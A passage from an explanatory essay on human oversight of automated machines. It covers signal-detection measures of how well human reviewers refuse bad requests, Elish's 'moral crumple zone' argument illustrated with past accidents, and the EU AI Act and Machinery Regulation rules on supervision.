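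| Reviewer | Bad requests refused, out of 20 | Good requests refused, out of 980 | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 98.0% |
| Refuses 61 at random | About 1 | About 60 | 92.1% |
| Looks at each request | 12 | 49 | 94.3% |

The reviewer who approves everything has the best score but is useless as a safeguard. Counting refusals doesn't distinguish the second reviewer from the third, because they refuse equally often, even though only the third reviewer's refusals depend on what is in the request.

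Two rates distinguish these reviewers. The hit rate is the share of bad requests that a reviewer refuses. For the third reviewer, it is 12 out of 20, or 60 per cent. The false-alarm rate is the share of good requests that a reviewer refuses. For the third reviewer, it is 49 out of 980, or 5 per cent. Both rates are about 6 per cent for the random reviewer and zero for the reviewer who approves everything.

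Signal detection theory, which psychologists also use to study long watches, combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity called *d′* ("d-prime"):

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For the third reviewer, *z*(0.60) is 0.25 and *z*(0.05) is −1.64, so *d′* is about 1.9. The theory assumes that each request gives the reviewer an impression of danger, that the strength of this impression varies between requests, and that the reviewer refuses when it is strong enough. *d′* is the distance between the average impressions that bad and good requests make, measured in standard deviations. A value of zero means that the reviewer cannot tell bad requests from good ones.

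*d′* measures a reviewer's ability to recognise bad requests separately from their willingness to refuse them. Suppose that at busy times the third reviewer refuses only 6 of the 20 bad requests. If wrong refusals also fall, from 49 to 10, *d′* is still about 1.8. The reviewer can tell good requests from bad almost as well as before but has become reluctant to refuse, perhaps because refusing takes longer. If wrong refusals stay at 49, *d′* drops to about 1.1, which means the reviewer has become worse at spotting bad requests and needs more time or better images.

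The formula doesn't work when a rate is zero, because *z*(0) is infinite. A common fix adds half a refusal to each count of refusals and one request to each total. This gives the reviewer who approves everything a false *d′* of about 1.3, because there are so many more good requests than bad ones. Anyone who receives a *d′* from a company should ask for the four counts behind it.

Twenty bad requests give only a rough estimate of how often a reviewer catches them. If a reviewer refuses 12 of the 20, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true hit rate runs from about 39 to 78 per cent. With 60 refusals out of 100, it narrows to between 50 and 69 per cent. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each request can answer 1,000 in about five and a half hours. A company could therefore collect 100 bad requests from a single reviewer in a few weeks without making them more frequent.

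People detect a smaller share of signals when those signals are rare. If 2 per cent of test requests are bad but only 1 in 10,000 real requests is, the test will probably overstate how well the reviewer does in ordinary work.

The results also don't show whether the review is worthwhile. The third reviewer stops 12 bad requests but wrongly refuses 49 good ones. Ignoring the reviewer's time, that is worthwhile if letting a bad request through does more than about four times as much harm as refusing a good one. This is clearly true for a car passing a school bus, but it may not be for a robot choosing between two shelves.

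### Who takes the blame

A company may keep a person in the loop for reasons unrelated to the quality of decisions. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that people tend to blame an accident on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over the machine. The operator becomes a "moral crumple zone", absorbing blame and protecting the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

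One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another reading, which was wrong. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error, but managers had known for weeks about the blocked pipe that started the trouble and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

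In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. Its angle then became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. All 228 people on board died. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors.

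Elish links this pattern to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then fails, the autopilot has still met the standard, so only the pilot is left to blame.

The argument has limits, some of which Elish acknowledges. Operators do make harmful mistakes, and not every accident produces a scapegoat. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer, partly because investigators had spent months establishing the cause before the public heard about it. Elish also accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since a machine cannot answer to society in the same way. But she objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and seldom the designer's.

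Defenders of naming a responsible person can also argue that it makes that person more careful. Someone who will have to explain a decision has a reason to open a second camera view or complain about a bad screen. Research on automation bias gives this some support, since the bias appears to vary with accountability and is weaker among people doing their real jobs. But this evidence is indirect, because experts differ from online workers in many ways besides being answerable for their work.

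Blame can also make reviewers refuse more requests without judging them any better. Suppose the third reviewer, afraid of prosecution, starts to refuse anything doubtful. If *d′* stays at 1.9, the reviewer would have to wrongly refuse about 200 good requests instead of 49 to catch 17 of the 20 bad ones instead of 12. Responsibility improves judgment only if the person can use the extra care, for example by taking more time or getting a clearer picture.

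The test operator in Tempe is a mixed case. Days after the crash, the city's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the operator were possible. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was more than a scapegoat, because she had real control over the car and was not watching the road. But Uber had designed a job that people are known to do badly and failed to check how she did it, and nobody at the company was charged for those decisions.

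It is fair to hold people responsible for what they control, and a remote assistant usually controls less than a test operator. The assistant in Austin who wrongly answered "No" did not choose the question's wording, the images or what the car would do with the reply. If the car treats answers as advice, as Waymo says, the company can hardly blame the assistant when its software accepts a wrong answer.

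| Person | What the person controls | What the person can fairly answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Remote assistant | The answer to one question | Ignoring the images, or approving when they are too poor to judge |
| Test operator | Attention and the car's controls | Looking at a phone, or hiding tiredness |
| Operations manager | Staffing, shifts and when to suspend the service | An overloaded queue, or recordings that nobody reviews |
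| Designer | The question, the display and what happens if nobody replies | A misleading question, or a missing alert |

If a company uses hidden tests mainly to dismiss people, the tests can become another way to blame reviewers for the system's faults. When most reviewers miss the same bad request, the screen or the workload is more likely to be at fault than the staff.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

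The European Union's AI Act has the best-known legal rule on human oversight. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the people assigned to oversee it to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults
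- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state

This list covers much of what a person needs to refuse meaningfully, and its last item accounts for cases where stopping is unsafe. The list does not mention how much time the person must have. The requirement on automation bias is also weak if Parasuraman and Manzey are right that instructions cannot prevent the bias, because a supervisor can know about it and still give in to it.

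The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

Few of the machines discussed here come directly under Article 14. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems and stopped them from applying directly to machinery. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the European Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, a separate law on machine safety. Article 14 already did not apply directly to cars covered by EU vehicle-approval law.

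| Use | Source of the human oversight rules | Date from which they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous mobile machine, such as a warehouse robot | Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| Uses the AI Act lists as high-risk, such as remote biometric identification | Article 14 | 2 December 2027 |
| Surgical robot with an AI safety component that needs outside assessment | Article 14 | 2 August 2028 |
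| Machine with a high-risk AI safety component | New requirements in the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| Automated car | EU vehicle law, which is to take the AI Act's requirements into account | No date in the AI Act |

Older designs may be exempt from Article 14 for much longer. If a company has sold one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply, it can keep selling the same model without complying until it makes a significant change to the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

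Trade unions opposed the change for machinery. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a forklift driver whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague, and who has no record showing why. It argues that the safeguards are unresolved until 2028, and that designers, manufacturers and the companies that use the machines, rather than workers, should be accountable for new risks.

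Their complaint about timing is weaker than it looks, because the decision to move machinery did not by itself lengthen the wait. The deadline for the new machinery requirements is the day Article 14 starts to apply to other regulated products. Their worry about content is more serious. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation by a French organisation that follows workplace risks, says that lawmakers meant to reorganise the obligations without removing them, but that the result will depend on what the Commission writes.

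### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The Machinery Regulation already has rules on supervising autonomous mobile machinery, meaning machines that move and work without constant interaction with an operator. The version on EUR-Lex defines supervision as remote and "non permanent", so the supervisor need not watch all the time. From a distance, the supervisor may only start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position. These commands must work only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or on a screen, and the machine's protective devices are working.

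The machine has to give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of what it is doing, and alert them when a dangerous or unforeseen situation requires intervention. It must not run if the supervisory function is inactive. However, the function can be active when the supervisor is not paying attention, for example if they have fallen asleep in front of a working screen.

The regulation makes up for this by relying less on the supervisor. The machine's control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even while it is carrying out a remote order. The machine must also work in a guarded area, detect people and obstacles nearby, or both if the risk requires it. For a warehouse robot, these requirements are a better safeguard than constant watching because they still work when the supervisor looks away. They do not help with dangers the sensors miss, since the same machine has to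 recognise a situation before it can alert anyone.

### Whether the law requires proof that oversight works

Neither Article 14 nor the machinery rules on supervision requires a company to show that its supervisors catch errors. Article 14 comes closer, because a regulator could reasonably ask how a company knows that people can "effectively" oversee its system. Other parts of the AI Act require developers to test high-risk systems and document their assessment of the oversight measures. But a developer could describe the screen, the training and the stop button without testing whether staff refuse a bad request.

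The Omnibus also limits what regulators can expect of training. Companies must support their staff's understanding of AI, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

Technical standards could still fill this gap. A company that follows the EU's official standards for the AI Act is legally presumed to comply with the requirements they cover. Only one of these standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers keep up to date. The others were still in development, so their drafters could include a test with hidden bad requests and require companies to report the four counts at normal and peak workload. Machine manufacturers may use the AI Act's standards until the Machinery Regulation has its own, so the test could also apply to robots.

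Regulators elsewhere can ask for these results without waiting for a standard. When robotaxi companies refused to tell Senator Markey how often their staff intervene, they argued that the raw number would be misleading. Reporting a hit rate and a false-alarm rate would largely address that objection, because neither depends on how often the cars ask for help.
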